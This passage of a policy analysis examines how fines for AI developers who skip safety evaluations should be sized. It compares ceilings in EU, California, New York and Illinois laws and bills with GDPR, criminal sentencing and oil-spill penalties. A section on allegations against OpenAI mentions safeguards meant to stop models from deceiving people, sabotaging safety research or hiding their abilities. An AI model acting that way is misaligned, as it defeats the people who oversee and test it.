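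The threat of a lawsuit is less likely to deter catastrophic AI risks than ordinary ones, because the developer may never be sued or may be unable to pay. A harm that follows one launch in 1,000 may never occur during the careers of the managers who took the risk, and if it does, it may bankrupt the developer. It may also be untraceable. If a terrorist used a model in private to design a pathogen, the victims of the resulting epidemic would have little hope of finding out which model it was, or whether any model had been involved. By contrast, a business that loses $50,000 because an AI accounting tool misfiled its taxes knows which tool it used, and the vendor can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to deter the vendor.

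Developers' greater knowledge is still a reason to prefer liability for harm. Ease of detection can favour either liability or penalties for the breach itself. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an oil shipper's badly maintained tanks may be easier to discover than a leak at sea. A skipped AI evaluation can be harder to discover than a badly maintained tank, so penalties for the breach depend heavily on audits and reporting.

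In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack the knowledge to set perfect standards and companies take too little care when they may escape liability. Another reason to use both is that liability for harm gives a developer a reason to release fewer models, or to hold back one that passed its evaluation but still seems dangerous, while a fine for skipping an evaluation does not. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending the deterrence formula to catastrophes that no court could compensate, by adding to the damages for smaller accidents.

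### Worse breaches must cost more

If every breach carried the same maximum fine, a developer that had already skipped its evaluation would risk no larger fine by forging the results. Economists call the incentive to choose the less harmful of two offences *marginal deterrence*, and it exists only if the more harmful offence carries a larger penalty.

The size of the fines matters as well as their ranking. Suppose forging the results cuts the invented developer's chance of paying from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If the fine is $200 million either way, forgery reduces its expected payment from $40 million to $10 million. To remove that advantage, the fine for forgery would have to be at least $800 million, so a rule that only doubled the fine for concealment would not be enough.

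Fines alone cannot solve this problem if the law caps them too low. If every fine were capped at $200 million, a forger would expect to pay at most $10 million. To keep an honest omission from costing more than that, the regulator would have to limit its fine to $50 million, but the $40 million gain from the omission would then far exceed the expected fine. Polinsky and Shavell describe the general conflict, in which a schedule of fines that rises steeply enough to discourage the worst acts may have to start too low to discourage lesser ones. They note that the state can also raise the chance of detecting the worse act, for instance by having auditors compare test reports with the computing records of the tests.

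The fine should also increase with the length of the breach. A single fixed fine for a late evaluation gives a developer that is already 90 days late no reason to carry it out on day 91. If the $40 million accrued evenly over the 90 days, each day of delay was worth about $440,000 to the developer. If the developer has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay the fine, each extra day should add about $2.2 million to it.

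A developer that reports its own breach should pay a smaller fine, and the regulator can calculate how much smaller. If the fine is $250 million and a developer that stays silent has a 20 per cent chance of paying it, silence costs $50 million on average. The regulator could offer a fine of $49 million for self-reporting, which is slightly less than the average cost of silence but still more than the $40 million the developer gained. The regulator would also learn of the breach early enough to order the evaluation. A complete waiver, like the one the FAA gives for inadvertent violations, would reward a deliberate breach, because the developer could confess later and keep its profit.

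### When a penalty is too large

A penalty far above *H*/*p* can discourage actions the public wants. Suppose the developer discovers that its current model helps people break into computers and the replacement fixes the flaw. Waiting for the outside experts would leave the old model in use for 90 more days. If the replacement carries little risk, releasing it at once may be the safer choice, but a developer facing a ruinous fine would wait. A regulator can deal with foreseeable cases by granting exceptions, if it can answer quickly.

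Customers may bear part of the cost as well. Calandrillo (2012) warns that enormous punitive awards based only on how offensive the conduct was can over-deter companies and raise prices. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, observe that when a corporation pays, its shareholders and customers often suffer instead of the employees at fault. A manager who earned a bonus for the early launch may have left the company by the time it pays.

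Heavy penalties also encourage defensive paperwork. A company that fears a regulator will wrongly find it at fault has a reason to take more precautions than are useful. Under a framework that promises "appropriate" testing, a developer could commission reports that would look good in an investigation but make no model safer. The engineers who write them would have less time for real tests.

A higher fine also makes concealment more valuable. If an omission and a forgery carry the same fine, concealment that cuts the chance of paying from 20 to 5 per cent saves the developer an expected $30 million when the fine is $200 million, and $150 million when it is $1 billion. A higher fine for forgery removes that incentive only if investigators sometimes catch forgeries.

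These dangers are smaller when a duty is unambiguous. A company can be sure whether it filed an incident report within 15 days or commissioned the promised evaluation, so it can avoid the fine at a known cost, and setting the fine too high does little damage. Companies will find it much harder to be sure that a safeguard was adequate. In those cases, regulators should set the fine closer to *H*/*p*, or order a correction first and fine the developer if it refuses.

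### Evidence on fines and publicity

**The day-care experiment.** Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found in *A Fine is a Price* that a small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, whereas the formula implies that a fine that is too small will at worst have no effect. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents came late. After recording late arrivals for four weeks, they introduced a small fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly during the twelve weeks of the fine and did not fall after it ended.

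The usual explanation is that parents had seen punctuality as an obligation to the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy cheaply. A French city that fined late parents had the opposite result. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. It also involved parents in designing the scheme and explained the trouble lateness caused staff.

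Unlike the parents in the Haifa daycare experiment, a frontier developer has a finance department that will compare costs and gains whether or not there is a fine. But the experiment is relevant to arguments inside the company. A safety researcher who objects to skipping an evaluation can say that the company promised to do it. If the penalty is $1 million, a manager can answer that the law treats the omission as minor. The result is therefore a warning about token fines. It has no bearing on a fine of $200 million, because no parent in Haifa faced a fine larger than what being late was worth to them.

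In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined at least $40,000. Employers fined slightly less had committed similar violations but got no press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cut-off to isolate the effect of publicity on other workplaces, and found that they complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Duke University put the improvement in compliance at 73 per cent. OSHA would have needed another 210 inspections to achieve the same result.

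Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Publicity may have less effect as unions and local newspapers decline, according to an article from the American Economic Association.

The figure of 210 inspections does not carry over to AI. OSHA's press releases reached many nearby employers, some of whom may not have known that they could face such fines. The handful of frontier developers employ lawyers who follow every enforcement action, and journalists cover them constantly, so they would learn little from another press release. The effect through workers could be stronger, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. A public finding that a company forged its safety tests might drive away staff and government customers who would not leave over a fine. The prospect of such a finding would also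 give the company more reason to conceal the forgery, so publicity depends on good detection as much as fines do.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the systematic review mentioned earlier, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. Regulatory policies and combinations of several measures deterred corporate crime, but punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect.

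The formula would also predict that finding if most corporate fines are below the break-even point, so it may not count against large fines. A 20 per cent chance of a fine would not change the invented developer's decision, whether the fine was $50 million or $100 million. We can't tell from an average across many studies whether punishment fails in general or whether those companies faced too little of it. The evidence is also weak. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as low. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praises the review's diligence but notes that most of its tests had limits. The review supports combining fines with inspections and corrective orders more than it supports any particular level of fine.

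Averages can also hide large differences between companies. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time, none of them specifically about AI developers. Many companies broke the law occasionally, while others did so often or not at all. According to the review, oversight that managers see as excessive or unfair could provoke further offences, a concern that Ayres and Braithwaite shared.

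There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can examine each one's record instead of relying on an industry average. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a higher fine for a repeat offence makes economic sense only if the ordinary fine deters too little. A second deliberate breach is good evidence that the ordinary fine is too low. If the invented developer pays $210 million and then skips another evaluation to launch early, it probably gained more than $40 million the first time, or thinks its chance of being fined is below 20 per cent. The regulator should correct its estimate and base the next fine on it.

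## Maximum fines in AI safety laws and bills

A fine has to exceed $200 million to make skipping the evaluation unprofitable for the hypothetical developer. As of December 2026, the EU AI Act allows a fine that large, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois allow at most $1 million for a first violation.

Much of this gap comes from how each legislature defined its maximum fine. The maximum can be a fixed sum for each violation, a sum for each day a violation lasts, a share of the company's worldwide turnover, or a share of what it spent on computing power to train its models. Actual fines usually fall below the maximum, but if the maximum itself is too low to deter a breach, even a strict regulator can't impose a fine that would.

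### Ceilings in enacted laws

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 101 limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The invented developer, with $20 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $600 million. At a 20 per cent chance of paying, that fine would cost it $120 million on average, three times its $40 million gain. The maximum fine would still cancel the gain if that chance fell to 7 per cent.

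Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover weakens the rule for companies that grow very quickly. If the hypothetical developer had earned only $5 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $150 million and its average cost $30 million, so the breach would be profitable.

The same maximum fine applies to a provider that misleads the Commission, refuses it access to a model or ignores a measure it has requested. Article 101 does not specify whether a provider that breaks a safety duty and then obstructs the investigation could be fined up to 3 per cent for each breach. If it could not, a provider that already expected the maximum fine would not risk a larger one by obstructing the investigation.

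The maximum fines in the state laws don't depend on the developer's size. The California Legislature set the maximum in SB 53 at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, enacted as *Public Act 0538* (Illinois General Assembly), sets the same maximums as New York and also allows a fine for failing to arrange the yearly audit.

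A $1 million fine would cost the hypothetical developer $200,000 on average, or 0.5 per cent of its gain. Even if the developer were certain to pay, early sales would cover the fine in a little over two days. The Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three states could then fine the developer for the same breach, but the total for a first violation would be only $3 million.

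New York and Illinois also have a daily penalty for registration failures. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), New York can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information. Illinois has the same rule. A full year without a statement would cost a developer $365,000 in each state.

### Two bills with higher ceilings

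The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create federal duties similar to those in the state laws. Its maximum fine is also $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. If the invented developer's breach lasted the 90 days until the outside experts finished their evaluation, the maximum would be $90 million.

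That is 90 times the Californian maximum, but if the developer has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay it, the expected fine is only $18 million. The breach is profitable however long it lasts, because each day of early release earns the developer about $440,000 and adds only $200,000 to the expected fine.

The bill might still deter the developer by making discovery more likely. With a $90 million fine, the expected fine would exceed the $40 million gain if the chance of paying it were above about 44 per cent. The bill would require yearly compliance audits. The largest developers, probably including the one in this example, would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report to the government at least every six months.

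All this assumes that skipping an evaluation is a violation that continues from day to day, but the bill does not specify whether it is. A prosecutor could argue that the developer is out of compliance until it completes the evaluation. The developer could answer that it broke its framework only once, on the day it released the model, which would make the maximum fine $1 million.

Its maximum fine for defying an emergency order is much higher, at $10 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model's development or use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The daily fine is more than 20 times what the invented developer earns from a day of early release, and the government would probably notice if a company kept selling a suspended model. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. But a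 missing evaluation would not by itself prove an imminent risk, so these penalties would rarely apply to breaches like the invented developer's.

The bill's basic penalty covers every frontier developer, including those too small for the state penalties. The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would probably displace most of what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require. A developer whose breach lasted only a day or two could then face a smaller total penalty than the three states can impose together.

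The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 per cent. The version sent to the governor, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model only if its training cost more than $100 million, so the cap for such a model would have been at least $10 million.

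If the hypothetical developer's model cost $1 billion to train at market prices, the maximum fine would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. A first violation would then cost the developer $20 million on average and a later one $60 million, and only the later one would cost more than the developer gains from it.

But the hypothetical developer would probably have paid nothing under SB 1047. The percentage penalties applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. Its model caused no harm, and the Attorney General would have struggled to show an imminent threat from a model that nobody had evaluated. SB 53 has a far lower maximum fine but lets the state fine a developer for a breach that did no harm.

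The table compares the maximum fines for the invented developer. It treats the breach as a single violation, except under the FRONTIER Act, where it counts 90 days. The SB 1047 figures assume $1 billion in training costs and a breach serious enough to qualify.

| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | Highest fine | Average cost at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | $600 million | $120 million |
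| SB 53, California | In force | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | Framework duty starts January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $90 million | $18 million |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | $100 million, then $300 million | $20 million, then $60 million |

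### What each kind of ceiling measures

A fixed sum is the easiest to apply because nobody has to argue about the developer's accounts, but it is a weaker penalty for larger developers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any developer that the state penalties cover, and 0.005 per cent for the hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion.

A maximum fine set as a share of turnover rises as a company grows, with a one-year lag, but has little connection to the breach. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud computing faces a much higher maximum than a specialist AI company that makes the same mistake. For a well-funded laboratory with few sales, the maximum may be only the €15 million floor, even if its model is more dangerous.

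Training cost fits that laboratory better, because it measures what the company put into the model and doesn't depend on sales. But training may become cheaper without the models becoming safer. If a new method let the hypothetical developer train an equally dangerous model for $200 million, its maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Developers and regulators could also disagree about the cost, since the bill based its calculation on market prices, which a company that trains on its own chips doesn't pay.

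None of these maximum fines depends on the developer's gain from the breach, even though that gain determines whether the breach is profitable. A legislature could set the maximum at the existing limit or a multiple of the gain, such as ten times, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer, ten times the gain would be $400 million, which would deter the breach if the chance of having to pay were above 10 per cent. The regulator would have to prove the gain only if it sought a fine above the existing limit.

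### How the state ceilings fell

The maximum fine proposed in California fell in two steps. The veto of SB 1047 ended that bill's percentage-based maximums. An earlier version of SB 53 then set a maximum of $10 million, which the legislature cut to $1 million in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the cut among the changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns.

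The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which matters as much as the size of the fine. If audits had raised the chance of paying a fine from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected fine for one violation would have been $5 million under the earlier version and $200,000 under the final one.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic and a coalition of civil society groups, labour organisations and AI safety groups supported it. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

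New York's ceiling fell further. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the RAISE bill as introduced in March 2025, allowed fines of up to 5 per cent of the total computing cost of training all of a developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15 per cent for a later one. If that cost had been $3 billion for the invented developer, the maximum fines would have been $150 million and $450 million. With a 20 per cent chance of paying, the expected cost would have been $30 million and $90 million.

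The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had replaced the percentages with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million by the time the legislature passed it in June 2025. An amendment in 2026 cut these to the present $1 million and $3 million. Together, the two changes lowered the hypothetical developer's maximum fine for a first violation by more than 99 per cent in about a year, based on the assumed training costs.

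Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the 2026 change brings New York closer to California and may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. Easier compliance is a reasonable argument for similar duties and definitions, since a developer would rather write one framework than several. It is a weaker argument for similar fines, because a company can follow the same framework in both states even if the fines differ.

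A better defence of the lower fines is that New York also reduced developers' duties. The 2025 version prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own framework and to make reports. Few people would want a $30 million fine for an incomplete report, but both versions tie the amount to the severity of the violation. A court could therefore already have imposed a small fine for a minor breach, so the lower maximum mainly protects developers that commit serious ones.

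The 2025 version also let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to stop or correct the violation. The current penalty clause mentions only the fine. It is unfortunate that New York weakened both remedies, because a low maximum fine would matter less if the state could force a developer to complete a missing evaluation before selling the model.

The bill's sponsors argued for binding penalties because voluntary promises had failed. Assemblymember Alex Bores said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that companies had not kept to their earlier commitments, and that the bill required less than they had promised. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported Senator Andrew Gounardes's claim in June 2025 that the bill ensured "no one has an incentive to cut corners". The maximum fine was then $30 million for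 a repeat violation. At a 20 per cent chance of paying, the invented developer's expected cost would have been $6 million, which would have reduced its incentive from $40 million to $34 million. The final version of the bill leaves almost the whole $40 million in place.

The publicity from a court finding may well cost a developer more than the fine itself, but only if the state brings a case.

### Counting violations: the allegations against OpenAI

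When a law sets a fixed sum per violation, the total fine depends on what counts as one violation. SB 53 does not define this or say whether each day of a breach counts separately. Two sets of allegations against OpenAI illustrate this uncertainty.

The first allegation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company's safety framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

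OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that its tests for long-range autonomy were indirect, with no definitive test available to it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

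The ambiguity could affect whether there was a violation and how many there were. If the Midas Project is right, the missing safeguards would be one violation of the framework, and a public statement that OpenAI had complied might be a second violation. Unclear wording would support SB 53's good-faith defence for false statements, but the statute has no such defence for breaking the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI had honestly misread it, the court could reduce the fine, but there would still be a violation.

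The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not say whether it was investigating.

The Midas Project's second set of allegations, in September 2026, raises the counting problem more directly. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, OpenAI undertook to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

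OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how OpenAI's practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

This answer is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI published a cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra and could argue that it served the same purpose as a tier. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI may have no substitute for a tier in that category.

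If a court found that the missing tiers broke the law, it could count the violations in several ways. The table also shows New York's fines for the same facts, assuming that the RAISE Act is already in force and that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent".

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole practice of leaving out tiers | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
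| Each release | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each category in each release | 12 | $12 million | $34 million |
| Each category in each release, plus an incomplete report for each release | 15 | $15 million | $43 million |

The last row is possible because SB 53 penalises both breaking a framework and failing to publish a compliant document. A developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report it publishes with each model, so a missing assessment could breach both duties. OpenAI could argue that it committed fewer violations. For example, if it had assigned tiers but kept them private, the three incomplete reports might be the only violations. It could also argue that harmful manipulation falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which would remove one category from each release.

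New York's figures depend on another undefined word, "subsequent". A subsequent violation could be any violation after the first, or only one that the developer commits after a court has penalised it. The second reading would reduce the maximum for twelve violations from $34 million to $12 million. Repeat offenders are usually punished more heavily because they ignored a warning, which fits this reading. But it would also let a developer commit many breaches at the lower rate before the first case ended.

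Counting violations by the day has a much larger effect. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had applied and the twelve omissions were continuing violations that lasted 60 days on average. There would be 720 violations and a maximum fine of $720 million. If the court instead treated the whole practice as one violation lasting a single day, the maximum would be $1 million. A judge would probably impose far less than $720 million, but the parties would negotiate any settlement without knowing which maximum applied.

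Even if a court counted violations generously under SB 53, the fines would not be enough to deter the hypothetical developer. If its outside experts had promised to test five dangerous capabilities, a court might find five violations of the framework and a sixth for an incomplete report. The maximum fine would then be $6 million, which would cost the developer $1.2 million on average. To reach $200 million, the Attorney General would have to find 200 separate violations in one skipped evaluation.

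## How an actual fine is set below the maximum

The European Commission could fine the hypothetical developer up to $600 million for skipping its evaluation, but it can set a much lower fine. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made.

The Article doesn't assign weights to these factors. It doesn't mention the developer's gain, its past record, whether it confessed, or how likely it was to escape detection, although the requirement that fines be "dissuasive" lets officials consider all of these. It also leaves open whether a commitment counts by reducing the fine for a developer that signs a code or by increasing it for one that breaks a code.

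SB 53 names only one factor for setting the penalty, the severity of the violation. The Attorney General has to sue for the penalty, so a judge will decide what makes a violation severe. The judge could borrow from California's unfair competition law, which lists the number of violations, how long they lasted, whether they were wilful and the defendant's net worth. The choice of factors makes little difference to a large developer while the maximum is $1 million, but it would matter a great deal if the legislature raised the maximum.

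Other fields have more developed methods. European data protection authorities start from a share of the maximum fine, US criminal courts usually start from a table or from the gain or loss from the offense, and penalties under US water pollution law can start from the number of barrels spilled.

### Data protection fines: a share of the maximum

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets its maximum fines much as the AI Act does. For the more serious category of infringement, the maximum is 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) give national authorities a common method with five steps:

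1. Identify the conduct and decide how many infringements it contains.
2. Choose a starting amount, based on the seriousness of the infringement and the company's turnover.
3. Raise or lower it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check that the result is within the legal maximum.
5. Ask whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

The second step largely determines the fine, by setting a starting amount based on how serious the infringement is. This amount is up to 10 per cent of the maximum for low seriousness, 10 to 20 per cent for medium, and 20 to 100 per cent for high. In the Board's examples, an online shop that answers 5 per cent of its customers' requests for their data up to three months late is in the low band. A hospital is in the medium band because staff who changed departments could still open their old patients' files. A telephone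 company is in the high band because it gave marketers the numbers of 4 million customers, against the advice of its own data protection officer.

The AI Office is not bound by these guidelines, but applying the bands to the invented developer shows what they would do.

| Seriousness | Starting fine | Average cost at a 20% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $60 million | Up to $12 million |
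| Medium | $60 million to $120 million | $12 million to $24 million |
| High | $120 million to $600 million | $24 million to $120 million |

The skipped evaluation most resembles the telephone company's conduct, because the developer knew what its framework required and ignored it for profit. Nobody was hurt, but the Board counts likely damage as well as actual damage. In the hospital example, it gave weight to the 20,000 files that staff could have opened, although staff were known to have opened files only 16 times. A regulator would therefore probably choose the high band. If the developer had honestly misread an ambiguous framework, the medium band would be more likely.

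This choice largely determines whether the fine deters. The $200 million needed to cancel the developer's gain is a third of the maximum, so only a starting amount in the high band can reach it. A starting amount at the bottom of that band would still be $80 million short.

Aggravating circumstances might not close the gap. In another of the Board's examples, a sports club uses facial recognition at its entrance two years after being fined for using fingerprint readers, and the authority raises the new fine by 30 per cent, from €2 million to €2.6 million. The Board also treats profit from an infringement as a reason to increase the fine. If the AI Office started at $120 million, added 30 per cent for an earlier breach and then added the $40 million gain, the fine would be $196 million, still slightly too low.

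The Board warns that its percentages are not precedents, and a regulator could set a higher fine after the final check on dissuasiveness. But the listed factors do not include the chance of escaping detection, even though it accounts for the whole difference between a $40 million fine and a $200 million one. The AI Office could fix this by estimating that chance during the final check.

The Board's adjustment for turnover may be fair to a small shop, but it would work badly for AI because a laboratory with low sales can have billions from investors. Companies with more than €500 million in turnover get no reduction, but for a company with €2 million to €10 million, an authority may cut the starting amount to between 0.3 and 2 per cent of its usual level. Suppose a well-funded laboratory has sales of €5 million and faces a maximum fine of €15 million under the AI Act. The starting amount for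 a highly serious breach would normally be at least €3 million. After the reduction, it would be between €9,000 and €300,000.

The Board is stricter about good behaviour. It does not reduce a fine for ordinary cooperation, or for a clean record, because companies are supposed to obey the law. It can reduce a fine if the company confesses, but only if the company had no legal duty to report. By that rule, a developer could get a reduction for volunteering that it had skipped an evaluation, but not for filing an incident report that the AI Act requires.

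### Criminal fines: a base amount and a score

US federal courts use a more arithmetical method to fine companies for crimes, and Boeing's 2021 penalty followed it. The AI safety laws create no such crimes, but a legislature or regulator could use the same method for civil penalties.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raise the table's top figure from $150 million to $200 million to adjust for inflation, effective 1 November 2026. The definition of gain suits a skipped evaluation well because it includes cost savings, and the Commission's example is the money a company saves by not testing a product in the required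 manner.

The court then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Managers took part in the offence or tolerated it | +1 to +5, depending mainly on the company's size |
| Similar misconduct in the past ten years | +1 or +2 |
| Violated a court order or probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstructed the investigation | +3 |
| Had an effective compliance programme | −3 |
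| Reported the offence promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | −5 |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility, without reporting first | −2 |

The score determines a range of multipliers. A score of 5 multiplies the base fine by 1 to 2, a score of 10 or more by 2 to 4, and a score of zero or less by 0.05 to 0.2. The court then adds any gain that the company has not already given up through compensation or other remedies.

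Suppose the invented developer has 3,000 employees, a senior executive approved the early launch, and its $40 million gain sets the base fine. The executive's involvement adds 4 points, for a score of 9 and a fine of $72 million to $144 million. Adding the gain brings the total to $112 million to $184 million. If the developer has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay, its average cost is $22 million to $37 million. That is less than the $40 million it gained, so the breach remains slightly profitable.

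Even with the worst possible score, the total is four times the gain plus the gain itself, or $200 million. The method can therefore make a breach unprofitable only if the chance of paying is above 20 per cent, unless the loss or the table gives a higher base. Actual crimes have a tighter limit, because federal law generally caps the fine for a single felony at twice the gain or loss if the court uses the gain or loss to justify the fine. Boeing's final criminal penalty of $487.2 million was exactly twice what it had saved.

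#### Is the credit for confessing large enough?

The largest available deduction, five points, would lower the developer's score from 9 to 4 and bring its total to between $72 million and $104 million, including the $40 million gain. The developer would be certain to pay this if it confessed, but would pay only $22 million to $37 million on average if it stayed silent. Confessing becomes cheaper only when the chance of getting caught reaches around 60 per cent.

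A bigger discount alone would not solve the problem. A regulator that wants developers to confess also needs a large fine for those that don't, because the discounted fine has to be less than the expected cost of staying silent but more than the $40 million gain. This is possible only if the ordinary fine is more than $200 million.

Few companies receive the credit. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) reports that only 1.5 per cent of organisational offenders over 30 years got the five-point reduction. Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced got credit for an effective compliance programme. These figures do not show how often companies confess, because prosecutors sometimes decline to charge those that do, and those companies are never sentenced. They do suggest that a developer's lawyers would seek leniency from prosecutors before trying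 to lower the score.

Chapter 8 also gives victims priority over the Treasury. A court must reduce a fine that would leave the company unable to compensate them, and it may reduce one that would threaten the company's survival. A similar rule would be useful after an AI accident, when a large fine could use up money that injured people need.

### Water pollution: a price per barrel

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started one of the largest oil spills in history. BP operated the well. The Clean Water Act let the government seek a civil penalty of up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

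The maximum therefore depended on two findings. In September 2014, the court found that BP had been grossly negligent, which nearly quadrupled the maximum rate per barrel. In January 2015, it put the spill at 3.19 million barrels. BP's maximum penalty was then $13.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion at the ordinary rate. 24/7 Wall St. (2015) gave a maximum of up to $18 billion, more than $4 billion higher, because it used the government's estimate of 4.2 million barrels.

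Within these maximums, the Act requires the court to set the penalty by considering the seriousness of the violation, the violator's economic benefit, culpability, history and efforts to limit the damage, other penalties for the same incident, and the effect of the penalty on the violator's business. BP settled in 2015, before the court had set a figure, and agreed to pay $5.5 billion plus interest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That was 40 per cent of the maximum, or about $1,700 per barrel. It was $2 billion more than any court could have imposed at the ordinary rate, so the finding of gross negligence strengthened the government's position.

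Anadarko's penalty shows how much culpability can affect the size of a fine within the maximum. The company owned a quarter of the well but did not operate it. In *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"*, the court calculated Anadarko's maximum penalty at about $3.5 billion, using the ordinary rate and the same 3.19 million barrels. It imposed $159.5 million, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is $50 per barrel and less than 5 per cent of the maximum.

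| | BP | Anadarko |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate per barrel | $4,300 | $1,100 |
| Maximum penalty | $13.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Actual penalty | $5.5 billion | $159.5 million |
| Paid per barrel | About $1,700 | $50 |

A fine per barrel grows with the damage, and the higher rate for recklessness gives companies a strong reason to avoid it. A skipped evaluation has no similar unit to count, so the closest substitute is probably the number of days the developer sells the model without the evaluation. If the invented developer had a 20 per cent chance of paying, a fine of about $2.2 million a day would cancel its gain, and a law could charge several times as much for a deliberate omission. Days are easy to count but measure risk poorly, because a model with a billion users can do more damage in a day than one in a small trial. For breaches that cause harm, a court could instead count the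 computers that attackers broke into or the people whose data they stole.

The RESTORE Act, passed after the spill, directed 80 per cent of BP's penalty to restoration in the Gulf region. None of the AI safety laws earmarks penalties for repairing damage.

### Breaking an earlier order: Facebook in 2019

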